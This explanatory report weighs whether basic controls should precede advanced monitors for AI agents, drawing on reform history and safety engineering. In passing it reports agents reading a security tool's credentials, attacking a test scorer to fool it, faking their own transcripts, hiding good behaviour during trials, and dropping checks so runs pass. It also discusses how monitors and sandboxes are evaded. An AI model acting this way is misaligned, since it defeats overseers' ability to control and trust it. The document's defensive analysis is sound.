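A developer that starts early could spend heavily on a shielded building while its staff still share administrator passwords, which an attacker would use instead. The Security Level 5 draft adds to NIST's existing catalogue and says that most controls from other high-security baselines are still necessary. The developer could also build a facility it never needs. The cheaper steps, such as designing the site and talking to chip makers, keep the option open without committing the full cost, and many of them are useful even if the facility is never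 built. The think tank IFP, which recommends that the US government coordinate this work over two to three years, argues that each of its proposed actions would improve security on its own.

An organisation should start work on each control early enough to have it when needed, but rely on it only once the simpler controls around it work. Even the hotel company, which will never build a shielded data centre, has a control that may take a long time to get. If its contract with the model vendor is renewed once a year, it should ask for access to the agent's reasoning logs at the next renewal, even if nobody is ready to read them yet.

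## What happened when other complex systems were reformed in stages?

The cybersecurity data doesn't settle whether the order of controls matters. Economists and officials have argued for decades about the order of reforms in public finance and in the move from planned to market economies. In a smaller case, US stock market regulators started two safeguards in the same month and finished them 14 years apart.

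### Public finance: control the cash first

In the late 1980s, New Zealand gave the heads of its government departments unusual freedom to spend their budgets on any mix of staff, offices and equipment, as long as they delivered the services they had agreed with a minister. Other governments wanted to copy this. In *Why Most Developing Countries Should Not Try New Zealand's Reforms* (1998), Allen Schick, an American budget scholar who had studied the reforms closely, advised most of them not to.

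Schick argued that New Zealand could rely on contracts because its officials and businesses already followed formal rules. In many poorer countries, the written budget had little to do with where the money went, and freeing managers from spending rules might make it easier for them to steal. Schick therefore wanted governments to control what they spend before controlling what they achieve, and to account for cash before accounting for costs. He also wanted officials to follow common rules before they were allowed to write their own.

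The most detailed guidance on order comes from *Good Practice Note on Sequencing PFM Reforms* (Diamond, 2013), which covers public financial management (PFM). It sets three priorities for every country: control over spending, then stable finances over several years, then value for money. A ministry that can't carry out one year's budget has little use for a three-year plan. The first stage includes realistic revenue forecasts, limits on what departments may commit to buy, prompt accounting, few bank accounts and working audits. Before going further, a country also needs adequate accounting software and laws that are enforced. It can then work on all three priorities in parallel.

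The standard for the first stage is modest. Diamond uses ratings from the Public Expenditure and Financial Accountability programme (PEFA), which grades countries' financial systems from A to D, and most of the targets are B or C+. A government that already has a successful advanced reform may keep it, even if it came too early.

Diamond's main evidence is that rich countries developed their systems in this order. Krause (2012), in *The sequencing debate is over… or is it?*, relays specialist Catherine Dom's objection that other countries don't all have to follow a path that some happened to take. Diamond also concedes that experts disagree about what belongs in the first stage, and that disagreement has lasted. Hadley and Allen (2025), in *Back to the Basics of PFM*, reviewed the literature and found broad agreement that low-income countries should concentrate on the basics, but no clear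 benchmark for when the basics are good enough. Another review, *Prioritising and sequencing public sector reform*, found the literature on the order of reforms contradictory and largely inconclusive.

Someone has to decide when a stage is finished, which is hard without a benchmark. Thailand set its benchmark too high. In the years before 2001, its budget office offered to relax detailed spending controls for any agency that met standards in seven areas, including procurement and internal audit. Hardly any agency qualified, and the old controls stayed in place. The hotel-software company could make the same mistake if it promised its engineers an overnight agent only once the logs were perfect.

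### Cambodia's four platforms

Cambodia's public finance reform is the best-known test of a staged plan. It used the platform approach, which Britain's aid department, DFID, promoted in *A Platform Approach to Improving Public Financial Management* (2005). A platform is a package of measures that raises the whole system to a level where the next package can work. Cambodia planned four platforms over 11 years, starting in 2004: a credible budget, sound accounts, a budget tied to policy, and accountability for results.

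The first platform was meant to take about two years and contained 27 activities and 254 actions. One was a trial of program-based budgeting, which most people would call an advanced reform. Two years after the deadline, officials had completed few of the activities as planned. The government declared the platform finished anyway, but many of its advisers disagreed. Neither side could prove its case because nobody had defined a "credible" budget precisely enough to test.

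Software took even longer. The plan relied on a finance information system, which the World Bank supported through a project that began in 2007. The World Bank's *Kingdom of Cambodia Public Financial Management and Accountability Project* (2016) reports that the attempt to buy the system collapsed in 2012. The Bank's evaluators rated the project unsatisfactory, but much of the trouble was unrelated to the order of reforms. Almost 30% of the money went to an outside purchasing agency, which the Bank had brought in after finding fraud in other projects. A later project installed a narrower system focused on the treasury. The evaluators advised governments to introduce program-based budgeting only once a finance information system fully works, since a trial in 25 Cambodian ministries had overwhelmed staff with extra transactions.

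By 2021 the results were better, though uneven. PEFA's *Cambodia 2022* (2022) reports that total spending came within 5% of the budget, which earned an A. Nine indicators had improved since 2015 and two had worsened. Procurement and the handling of unpaid bills still scored D+, although Diamond's guidance includes both in the core. Cambodia was then on its third platform and planned the fourth for 2023 to 2027, so the reforms will have taken at least 23 years instead of the planned 11.

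The assessment calls the platform approach effective, but the government did the assessment itself, with outside experts checking the work. Cambodia's economy also grew by about 7% a year between 2006 and 2014, and the money available to the government almost quadrupled, which would have made any sensible reform easier. Cambodia's experience shows that a government can keep to a staged plan for two decades and improve along the way, but not that a different order would have done worse.

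### Having a control and using it

Lant Pritchett, Michael Woolcock and Matt Andrews raised an objection that applies to basic and advanced reforms alike. In *Looking Like a State* (2012), they describe "isomorphic mimicry", in which a government copies the outward form of institutions that work elsewhere without acquiring their function. For example, it passes a procurement law, sets up an audit office and prints the forms, but officials keep buying from their relatives. They argue that this can last for years because the government receives aid and approval whether or not anything works better.

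There is good evidence of the gap. Andrews (2010), in *How Far Have Public Financial Management Reforms Come in Africa?*, compared PEFA grades for 31 African governments, converted to a scale from 1 to 4. Tasks averaged more than 2.5 when they were part of preparing a budget, required writing a rule or process, and involved few people at the centre. They averaged 1.9 when they were part of spending or checking the money, required following the rule in practice, and involved many people across government. Governments prepared budgets better than they carried them out, and the weakest controls were those that depended on the most people.

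An assessment can make this worse if it becomes the goal. Krause reports that governments sometimes begin a reform just to raise a poor PEFA grade. Similarly, an AI company that has to show an auditor a logging policy and an incident procedure could have both documents while the agent's log is empty and nobody responds to incident reports. Anthropic's biological-risk classifier also existed only in form for nearly a year, when it was part of a data pipeline but did not run.

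Pritchett and colleagues also warn against premature load bearing, which means expecting a new system to do more than it can. A new audit office that must suddenly approve every contract will either block all of them or approve them without proper review. The hotel company would make the same mistake if it relied on a week-old monitor, even with its controls in the right order, so it still has to test what each control does.

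Strong basic controls may even hinder later reforms. In an earlier study of seven governments, Andrews found that those with such controls didn't necessarily do better at managing for results, partly because powerful finance ministries disliked giving up control. The sample was tiny and included two US states, so it provides little evidence about the poorest countries. But a security team that has spent a year building approval rules may well resist replacing some of them with a monitor.

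### What the cross-country scores show

PEFA's grades should show whether two decades of such reforms have helped. In *Is PFM performance still improving* (2026), published on the IMF PFM Blog in January, a team of World Bank specialists concluded from 312 national assessments that average scores had risen moderately between 2005 and 2024. Six months later, *Are PEFA scores actually improving* (2026), on the same blog, disputed this. Only 10 to 20 countries have a new assessment in a typical year, and the two assessments from 2005 counted as much in the trend as the 26 from 2010. Averaging over three years at a time turned the slight rise into a slight fall.

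Following the same country over time is more useful. Of the 94 countries with more than one assessment, 35 improved, 44 got worse and 15 stayed the same. Only 12 gained at least half a point on the four-point scale, and only Georgia and the Kyrgyz Republic gained a full point. In an earlier count by PEFA's secretariat, which used only assessments under the 2011 version of the method, 53 of 93 countries improved. The choice of data reverses the result, so any general trend is probably small.

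The World Bank team also pointed out that, for 30 of 31 indicators, more countries had improved or stayed the same than had got worse. This is a weak test, because the countries would pass it even if nothing had changed. Using averages is also a problem, since PEFA (2025) notes that averaging indicators isn't part of its method.

None of these figures compares countries that did the basics first with countries that didn't, so they can't show which order works better. They show that reform programmes of any kind rarely produce a large improvement, so years of work on a control don't guarantee that it works.

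An AI company should find much of this easier than a finance ministry does. One engineer can set up a proxy in a week and test it the same afternoon, while a new spending rule requires thousands of officials to change their habits. Controls that depend on people are more like the ministry's reforms. Andrews's results suggest that incident reporting, which needs every engineer to take part, will probably lag behind access limits that one team runs centrally.

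### The stock market: five weeks and 14 years

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down roughly 9%, and shares in some large companies briefly traded at one cent. Market-wide trading halts had existed since the crash of 1987, but the fall didn't reach their threshold. A smaller safeguard did work at 2:45 p.m., when the Chicago exchange's software automatically paused trading in a major share-index future for five seconds. Its price steadied once trading resumed.

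The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock markets, pursued two remedies. One was a pause in trading of any stock whose price moved too far too fast. The other was the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single record of every order in US shares and listed options from when a customer places it until it trades or is cancelled.

| Date | Trading halts | Consolidated Audit Trail |
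|---|---|---|
| May 2010 | Exchanges propose pauses for single stocks | SEC proposes the trail |
| June 2010 | First pauses take effect | |
| July 2012 | | SEC adopts the rule |
| April 2013 | Price bands start to replace the pauses | |
| November 2016 | | SEC approves the detailed plan |
| November 2018 | | Exchanges begin reporting, a year late |
| 2019 | | Exchanges replace the main contractor |
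| June 2020 | | Brokers begin reporting |
| May 2024 | | Deadline for brokers to report full customer information |

The SEC approved the first pauses on 10 June 2010, 35 days after the flash crash. If a stock in the S&P 500 index moved 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes. The pauses didn't depend on knowing why a price had moved, so the SEC could introduce them before regulators published their joint report on the causes of the crash at the end of September. Investigators had to reconstruct the afternoon's trading from the records of many different markets. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a trader in London with helping to cause the crash, and people still argue about how much he contributed.

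The simple rule had to be revised. Erroneous trades in Washington Post shares triggered the first pause a few days after the rule took effect. The price bands that later replaced the pauses prevent many such errors by blocking trades outside a set range. But on 24 August 2015, when the market opened in a panic, the new system halted trading 1,278 times in 471 stocks and funds, which made it harder for traders to value some of the funds. A company that adds a circuit breaker to its agents should likewise expect to adjust the threshold after the first false stops.

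The audit trail was a much larger undertaking. When the SEC approved the plan in 2016, it estimated that the industry would spend about $2.4 billion to build the trail and $1.7 billion a year to run it and report to it. The central database alone eventually cost close to $250 million a year, several times the early estimates. Brokers objected to the cost, and privacy advocates objected to a government-ordered database of everyone's trades. In February 2025, the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report most individual customers' names, addresses and years of birth. In July 2025, a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's arrangement for dividing the costs between exchanges and brokers, and that year the SEC's new chairman called for a review of the whole system. The trail was operating by then, but its scope and funding were still in dispute 15 years after the crash.

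The trail also leaves out futures, including the share-index future that led the fall on 6 May 2010, so investigators of a similar crash would still have to combine records from two regulators.

The regulators proposed the trading halts and the record in the same month, and the halts, which were simpler, were ready first. This is closer to the advice to begin slow security projects early than to strict staged sequencing. The halts still needed some record, but they could use the price of each trade, which the exchanges already published. The hotel company can do something similar with a short list of the agent's commands and connections, plus a rule that stops the agent after too many refusals. It can add memory writes and saved web pages to the list later.

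The comparison is weaker for choosing the trigger. A falling price is a good sign of trouble in a market and is visible to everyone, but an agent that quietly reads the wrong file produces no such number. Counting refused calls will catch an agent that keeps attempting blocked actions, but not one that has found a way around the restrictions.

### Economic transition: the value of turning back

When communist governments fell in Eastern Europe, economists disagreed about whether to free prices, sell state firms and open trade all at once or one at a time. Mathias Dewatripont and Gérard Roland made the clearest argument for going one at a time in *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty* (1995). In their model, nobody knows in advance whether a set of reforms will turn out well. A government can introduce the whole set at once, or introduce one part and see what happens before deciding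 on the rest. People can vote to go back in either case, but undoing one reform costs less than undoing all of them.

Starting small therefore buys an option to stop cheaply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two reforms together have an even chance of success. Success is worth 100, and undoing both after a failure costs 60. Introducing them together has an expected value of:

0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 = 20

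Now suppose the government tries the first reform alone, and the trial shows reliably whether the pair will succeed. If it will, the delay reduces the gain to 90. If it won't, going back costs only 20:

0.5 × 90 − 0.5 × 20 = 35

The staged plan is worth more, and voters who would have rejected the full package may accept the trial. Dewatripont and Roland also found that a government benefits from starting with the reforms most likely to please people, because early success builds support for the harder ones.

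The calculation changes if the reforms depend on each other. Freeing prices while state monopolies still control supply may only make goods more expensive. Suppose the half-reformed economy loses 30 during the trial, whatever happens later. The staged plan is then worth 35 − 30 = 5, and introducing both reforms at once is better. In this example, staging is the worse choice whenever the interim loss exceeds 15.

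The trial also has to be informative. If it revealed nothing, the government would have to go ahead blindly after the delay and might still have to undo both reforms:

0.5 × 90 − 0.5 × 60 = 15

This is less than the 20 it could have had by introducing both at the start.

Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny described a harmful partial reform in *The Transition to a Market Economy* (1992). In the late 1980s, the Soviet Union let some private firms pay market prices while state firms still had to pay low official ones. Suppliers sold to whoever paid more, so state factories ran short of materials even when they could have made better use of them. China also had two sets of prices in the 1980s, but it kept enforcing the deliveries that suppliers owed under the plan and let them sell only the surplus at market prices. China's economy expanded rapidly with the old control still in force.

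It isn't clear from past reforms whether moving in stages works better than moving all at once. Poland freed most prices at once in January 1990, and its economy was growing again by 1992. Russia did much the same in January 1992, and its output shrank for most of the decade. The countries differed in their debts, their governments and much else, so the speed of reform alone can't explain their results.

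A halfway stage can also become permanent. Joel Hellman's *Winners Take All* (1998) found that the strongest resistance to further reform in post-communist countries often came from people who had benefited from the first steps. Some bankers, for example, profited from price differences that complete reform would have removed. A product team used to an agent with broad access and light monitoring may resist the next control for a similar reason.

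For AI, the option to turn back is mainly a reason to widen an agent's permissions in steps. The hotel company can give the agent access to one code repository, watch it for a month and revoke access if things go badly. This works only for reversible actions, so the first stage has to exclude irreversible ones. The option is much less useful for the controls themselves, because hardly anyone installs a log to test whether to keep it. Some controls also depend on each other, as free prices depend on competing suppliers. For example, an alert needs a person authorised to act on it, so the company should introduce both together.

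### Faster change and an active opponent

Governments had more time to reform in stages than AI companies do. Cambodia spent five years trying and failing to buy its software, but the work of a finance ministry changed little in that time, so the plan was still useful at the end. If an AI company took five years to build a monitor, the models it was designed for would no longer be in use. AI companies may also have to redo finished stages, because a sandbox that contains one model may fail to contain its successor six months later. Cambodia's budget office had no similar reason to recheck its ledgers every year.

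The second difference is that an AI system may work against the controls placed on it. This isn't entirely new, since officials hide spending and traders place false orders to mislead others. But when the SEC introduced its trading halts, it didn't have to expect trading programs to try to switch the halts off. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, read the credentials of the security tool that had detected them.

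A small trial is also less useful when the agent is uncooperative. Dewatripont and Roland's option has value only if the first stage is a fair guide to the next. An uncooperative agent might behave well during a trial in order to be trusted with more, which an economy doesn't do. Newer models often recognise tests, and an agent with few permissions has few chances to misuse them. The hotel company could watch its agent work in a draft copy of the code for a month and learn a good deal about its honest mistakes, but much less about what it would do with access to the live servers.

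## What are the arguments for and against putting the basics first?

Neither the cybersecurity data nor the history of staged reform shows that one order of controls prevents more harm than another, so the case for putting the basics first depends largely on argument. Supporters and critics sometimes fail to address each other's points because some arguments are about what to build or fund first and others are about what to rely on.

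### Advanced tools need what the basics produce

The most direct argument for putting the basics first is that monitors, evaluations and audits can't work without the records and limits that other controls provide, so a company should set up those controls first.

Kelly Herrell, chief executive of the data-security company Nol8, argues for starting with the basics in Help Net Security's *What to do first when you get 90 days*. Herrell would spend the first week finding out what the agents can reach and where the data goes, then enforce limits on the riskiest paths, because "everything more sophisticated depends on" visibility and enforcement there. Nol8 sells software for this, so the advice suits its business. Sure's *AGL-1* (2026) proposes a similar order for large companies. They would inventory their AI systems within 30 days, put access controls on the most sensitive work by day 60,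 and have records by day 90 that let someone reconstruct an agent's actions. Executive dashboards would come after day 180. Sure has no data on how well this order works.

Advanced oversight tools need basic controls, but it doesn't clearly follow that the basics should be built first. A monitor needs some kind of log, but not a finished one, and one person can write the monitor while another sets up the log. Herrell would even postpone some basic work, such as redesigning the company's whole identity system. The need for logs is a strong reason not to rely on a monitor until they work, because a monitor that receives no records will never raise an alert. Whether to build the logs before the monitor depends on who is available to do the work.

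### One team or two

An invented example shows how much staffing matters. Suppose a company loses 10 units a month with no controls, 6 with a basic control, and 2 with both a basic and an advanced control. The advanced control doesn't reduce losses on its own. A team needs 4 months to build the basic control and 8 to build the advanced one.

| Plan | Basic control ready | Advanced control ready | Losses over 12 months |
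|---|---|---|---|
| One team, basic control first | Month 4 | Month 12 | 4 × 10 + 8 × 6 = 88 |
| One team, splitting its time | Month 8 | Month 12 | 8 × 10 + 4 × 6 = 104 |
| One team, advanced control first | Month 12 | Month 8 | 12 × 10 = 120 |
| Two separate teams | Month 4 | Month 8 | 4 × 10 + 4 × 6 + 4 × 2 = 72 |

A single team should finish the basic control before starting the advanced one. Splitting its time delays the basic control by four months, which costs 16, without getting the advanced control done any sooner. Two separate teams do better still, because they finish the advanced control four months sooner. This takes more people at once, but the same 12 months of paid work in total.

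Building both controls in parallel is best here only because the teams can't do each other's work. If they could, both teams would spend two months on the basic control and then four on the advanced one, and losses would fall to 2 × 10 + 4 × 6 + 6 × 2 = 56. The real figure would be higher, because doubling the staff rarely halves the time. Order matters when two controls need the same people. A large AI developer has engineers who manage permissions and researchers who train monitors, so it would gain nothing by making the researchers wait. The hotel-software company has one security engineer for both jobs, so it has to choose which to do first.

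The assumption that the advanced control is useless alone is too strict, since a monitor with patchy logs usually catches something. Suppose it cuts losses to L a month by itself. Building it first then costs:

8 × 10 + 4 × L

This is less than 88 only if L is below 2, which would mean the monitor worked better alone than with the basic control. The basic control should still come first, mainly because it is quick to build. A single team should generally start with the control that saves more per month of work. The basic control takes 4 months to build and saves 4 a month. The monitor takes 8 months, so it would have to save 8 a month alone to match that.

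The order can change if the basic control takes longer to build than the monitor. Suppose the basic control takes 8 months, perhaps because hundreds of old programs share one account, and the monitor takes 4. Losses total 8 × 10 + 4 × 6 = 104 if the basic control comes first, and 4 × 10 + 8 × L if the monitor does, where L is the monthly loss with only the monitor in place. The monitor should then come first if it alone cuts monthly losses from 10 to anything below 8. So the case for building the basics first depends on their being quick to build, as well as on the tools being weak without them.

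### The same protection against every threat

A company rarely knows whether its next loss will come from a thief, a careless employee or a misbehaving model. Baseline controls help against all three, so it makes sense to fund them first if money is short. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of lifeboats, which a ship can carry without anyone predicting every way it might sink.

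*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) applies similar reasoning to agents. An agent has no career to lose, so fear of consequences doesn't restrain it as it does a human operator. Training may improve its behaviour, but the organisation still has to make the agent's important actions visible, reversible and open to review. The process that proposes an action also shouldn't be the only one that approves and audits it.

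One of DeBardeleben's examples shows the limits of general-purpose controls. An agent has to rescue a physics simulation that keeps failing. The quickest fix is to loosen a tolerance or drop a diagnostic check, which lets the run finish but hides a real fault. Access restrictions don't prevent this if the agent needs to change those settings to do its job. A log would record the change, but someone who understands the physics would have to notice that it matters.

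Basic controls can still limit the damage from permitted actions like these, for example if the scientists keep a copy of the old settings and can repeat the run. The range of threats is a good reason for a small company to fund the basics first, but it doesn't justify going without a monitor.

### What incident records can teach

Developers can't design a tool to detect a kind of harm they haven't thought of. Incident records show them which harms to look for, so an organisation should start collecting these records before it builds its tools.

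The Hugging Face break-in is an example. Wijk and colleagues found from the transcripts that the agents attacked mainly to learn how their test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents had already worked out how to produce the test answers. A monitor designed to catch them stealing the answers, the more obvious motive, could have missed much of this.

The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to look for the root causes of such incidents. METR suggests experiments that remove part of a model's training data to see how it influences the model's behaviour. These experiments are possible only if the developer knows what the data was. Records also help to set priorities. Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank the hazards they identified because they had no access to incident histories or to data on monitoring and code review.

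However, past incidents may be a poor guide to the worst ones. Carlucci and colleagues point out that a catastrophic loss of control has never happened, so there are no records of one. Developers can also stage attacks on their own monitors and learn from those. The argument therefore doesn't justify postponing a monitor, but it does support starting incident reporting immediately, because a company can't go back and collect the reports it missed.

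### False assurance

People may take more risks when they feel protected, and an impressive monitor can make managers feel protected even if its logs are full of gaps. A company with such a monitor could therefore be less safe than one that has no monitor.

The design researcher Don Norman discusses this problem, known as overcompensation, in his essay *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004). He takes the idea from the political scientist Scott Sagan. One of Norman's examples is that people with seat belts drive faster. Seat belts still save many lives, so any extra risk-taking cancels only part of the benefit.

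A monitor would do more harm than good only if managers responded more strongly than that. In the 12-month example, a single team that builds the advanced control first loses 120. If managers widen the agent's permissions as soon as the monitor is running, and monthly losses rise from 10 to 13 until the basic control is ready, the total loss is 8 × 10 + 4 × 13 = 132.

The extra loss comes from the managers' decision to rely on the monitor, not the decision to build it. Basic controls can also mislead people, as happened with Anthropic's test machines that were supposed to be offline.

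### Basics that are never finished

Critics of staging can point out that a company's systems keep changing, so its basic controls are never complete. A company that waited to complete them would never start on advanced oversight tools.

Carlucci and colleagues describe how controls weaken in ordinary use. Exceptions to permissions accumulate, staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and review requirements stay the same while the volume of code grows. Each change seems sensible, but they all respond to the same pressures and reduce the margin of safety. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that a related process is now happening in AI development, in which a practice that breaks a safety rule comes to seem normal because nothing has gone wrong yet. The term "normalization of deviance" comes from a study of the 1986 *Challenger* disaster.

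Waiting for perfection is also unrealistic in other fields. Dulac and colleagues report that the Space Shuttle had more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, though some had backups. At any time, NASA had more than 3,000 waivers that allowed the Shuttle to fly with unresolved problems. The Shuttle would never have flown if NASA had waited until it fully understood everything.

The best reply is that the basics have to be good enough, not finished. Sure argues that companies need a minimum set of controls on their riskiest work but not a perfect platform. The hotel company could define "good enough" with a test, such as whether the log captures 20 planted actions and whether a revoked key stops working within a minute. It would have to repeat the test because controls weaken. If the controls failed a later test, the company would reduce the agent's permissions but keep working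 on the monitor.

The Shuttle also shows the danger of settling for "good enough". Engineers had known for two decades that foam broke off the fuel tank during launch, and in 2003 a piece of it fatally damaged *Columbia*. Every exception to a basic control should therefore have an expiry date, so that someone has to justify renewing it.

### Faster models and weaker barriers

Controls designed for one model may also be out of date before a 12-month programme ends, though some are more at risk than others. Carlucci and colleagues describe a sudden gap that can open when a company switches to a new model, because its monitors are still calibrated to the old one. A withheld credential, by contrast, needs no recalibration. Rapid progress is therefore at least as much of a problem for a long monitor project as for the basics. A company can also narrow each new model's permissions until it has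 repeated its tests, although this puts it at a disadvantage if competitors don't do the same.

A related objection is that capable agents get past simple barriers. Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*) that focusing solely on securing test environments is a "losing battle". A developer can strengthen its sandboxes, she argues, but in six months its agents will be much more capable, and if they have the same motives they will look hard for gaps. She wants AI companies, researchers and governments to develop the science and minimum standards needed to ensure that models are no longer motivated to cheat.

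In the 12-month example, suppose a new model arrives after six months and gets past the basic control half the time, so that the control then saves 2 a month instead of 4. One team working in order would lose 4 × 10 + 2 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 100, still less than the 112 it would lose by splitting its time. Building the monitor first would be better only if the monitor alone cut losses below 5 a month and the new model didn't weaken it too.

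The new model would probably weaken it. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents in their dataset were clearly interested in tampering with their own transcripts, and some succeeded in faking parts of them. An agent that is better at escaping a sandbox is likely to be better at deceiving a monitor too. Changing agents' goals would avoid this problem, but developers can't yet reliably confirm that they have succeeded in doing so.

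Cotra's argument is a good reason to fund research on models' behaviour now, without waiting for the basics to be in place. But she objects only to relying entirely on barriers, and a barrier that will fail against next year's model can still prevent harm this year.

### Hazards between the controls

Engineers who study whole systems also object that a company may miss hazards that arise between its controls if it builds and checks them one at a time. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) notes that many accidents happen even when everything in a system works as intended. On this view, the company should design its controls together.

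In their imaginary AI developer, Carlucci and colleagues found several such hazards that can arise even when no part is broken. The monitor reads an agent's session after it ends, so its warning may arrive after a reviewer has approved the code. The reviewer reads the agent's explanation along with the code, and may check whether the code matches the explanation instead of judging the code independently. Over the months, the agent's work also becomes part of the tests and examples people use to judge its later work.

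Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, take a similar view of loss of control, in which a system is safe while people or programs keep it within set limits and becomes unsafe when that control fails. They use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety-critical industries that also works for security. The analyst lists the losses to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of who controls what and the feedback they receive. The analyst then asks how each command in the diagram could cause harm.

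The hotel company could apply this to its command to stop the agent:

| How the command could go wrong | What might happen |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The alert goes to an engineer who has left the company |
| Someone gives it in the wrong situation | The agent stops halfway through a database change |
| It comes too late | The agent's code is already on the live site |
| It doesn't last long enough | A scheduling program restarts the agent before anyone reads the log |

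In the last case, both programs work as intended. The circuit breaker stops the agent, and the scheduler restarts any job that stops. Testing either one alone would not reveal the problem.

This is a strong argument for designing controls together, but a company that does so can still build them in order. The design work also doesn't have to be a large project. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) explains that analysts can start with the most serious losses and add others later. It cites a Google pilot study on the reliability of the company's services, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. The study concluded that doing the analysis earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

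The hotel company's engineer could draw a first diagram in an afternoon. It would contain guesses, and Carlucci and colleagues say they haven't confirmed their own hazards with data from a real developer. But the engineer could check most of the guesses directly, for example by stopping the agent and seeing whether it restarts.

### When more safeguards make a system less safe

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a more pessimistic view after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that accidents are inevitable, or "normal", in systems that have both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part rapidly affects others.

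Safeguards can make this worse, because each one adds parts and connections. Perrow, in *Normal Accidents*, warned that typical precautions may create new kinds of accident, and at Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped to cause the meltdown. Dulac and colleagues describe how, at the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of metal that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. AI controls carry similar risks. If a monitor can stop every agent in a company, an attacker who takes over the monitor can too.

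In the best reply to Perrow, Dulac and colleagues argue that he considered only one way to improve safety, adding backups. Engineers can also remove hazards, simplify a system or loosen the connections between its parts. Air traffic controllers, for example, divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart that someone can correct a mistake in time. Similarly, removing a credential or an unused tool from an agent leaves fewer connections to go wrong. Perrow's argument is therefore a reason to begin with access limits that remove something. It counts against adding more and more monitors, but also against a policy engine with hundreds of rules, even though that is a baseline control.

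How far Perrow's theory applies to AI depends on the system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that applying it to a particular deployment requires an account of the relevant interactions. A single agent in a sealed sandbox may have few such interactions.

Sagan's concern is with adding more of the same protection. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at US nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could backfire. Besides overcompensation, Norman's essay explains two of Sagan's reasons:

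- **Common-mode failure.** One event disables several safeguards that were supposed to be independent. A DC-10 airliner had backup hydraulic lines, but an accident destroyed the part of the fuselage that held all of them.
- **Shirking.** People check less carefully when they know that others are checking too. More than 100 people reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft, and it still crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down.

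Sagan illustrated shirking with a guard who is 75% effective alone. Each time the force grows by one, every guard loses 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed how much the result depends on this assumption. If each of n guards independently stops an attack with probability p, the force stops it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table compares Sagan's assumption with two of Bunn's alternatives, in which each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by a percentage of its current level:

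| Guards | Sagan: minus 15 points each time | Bunn: minus 15% each time | Bunn: minus 5% each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, six guards are useless, while under Bunn's they are much better than one. Bunn noted that no public data showed which assumption was right, and recommended using mock attacks to find out. An AI company can do the same by planting harmful changes in code and comparing how many one reviewer catches with how many two reviewers catch.

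Later work suggests that common-mode failure is the more serious problem. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a security force as it grew. Common-mode errors made the system backfire, while shirking wasted resources and made those errors worse. Overcompensation alone did not make the system backfire, but it left the system more vulnerable to common-mode errors. AI controls can also share a weakness. Carlucci and colleagues modelled a developer in which the same policies shape the agent's permissions, the review of its code and the monitor's alert thresholds, so loosening those policies weakens all three controls.

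AI agents also seem to shirk. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked single agents and teams of nine to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs low, but it couldn't do both. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for software built by teams than for software built by single agents. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap for the same model was only 3 points.

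Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished sepsis software, notice the harm and try to fix it, and these differences accounted for 84% of the gap across the five models tested. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent in charge of safety who could change any file. All the models came from Anthropic, and the researchers deliberately chose conflicting goals, so the gap may differ for other models or goals.

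These findings are about how many checks to build and who is responsible for them. They suggest that a company should make one person responsible for an agent's safety before it adds a second reviewer or another monitor, but they don't show whether basic controls should come before advanced ones.

### Short openings after an incident

The last objection is political. After a serious incident, leaders approve budgets and rules they would normally refuse, but their interest soon fades. A company or government that uses this time only for simple measures may lose its chance to get ambitious ones approved.

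Sagan notes that after a disaster, officials are under pressure to show that they are doing something, even if its causes are still uncertain. This makes it doubtful that measures adopted in a hurry will be worth having. Bunn gives an example from after the 2001 attacks, when the US nuclear regulator ordered more security. Interviews with guards and other sources gave some evidence that certain plants responded by making their existing guards work longer hours, weakening background checks and training, and holding down pay. These plants may have had more guards on duty without being much more secure.

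The objection is strongest for things that need approval, such as money, staff or a legal duty to report incidents. An organisation can ask for these immediately and take more time to decide how to use them. In the hotel company's case, the best time to ask may be the week after the false booking, when managers are most likely to agree to hire a specialist in AI monitoring. The existing engineer would still start with the permissions, but work on the monitor would no longer be delayed. In the 12-month example, this would reduce the loss from 88 to 72.
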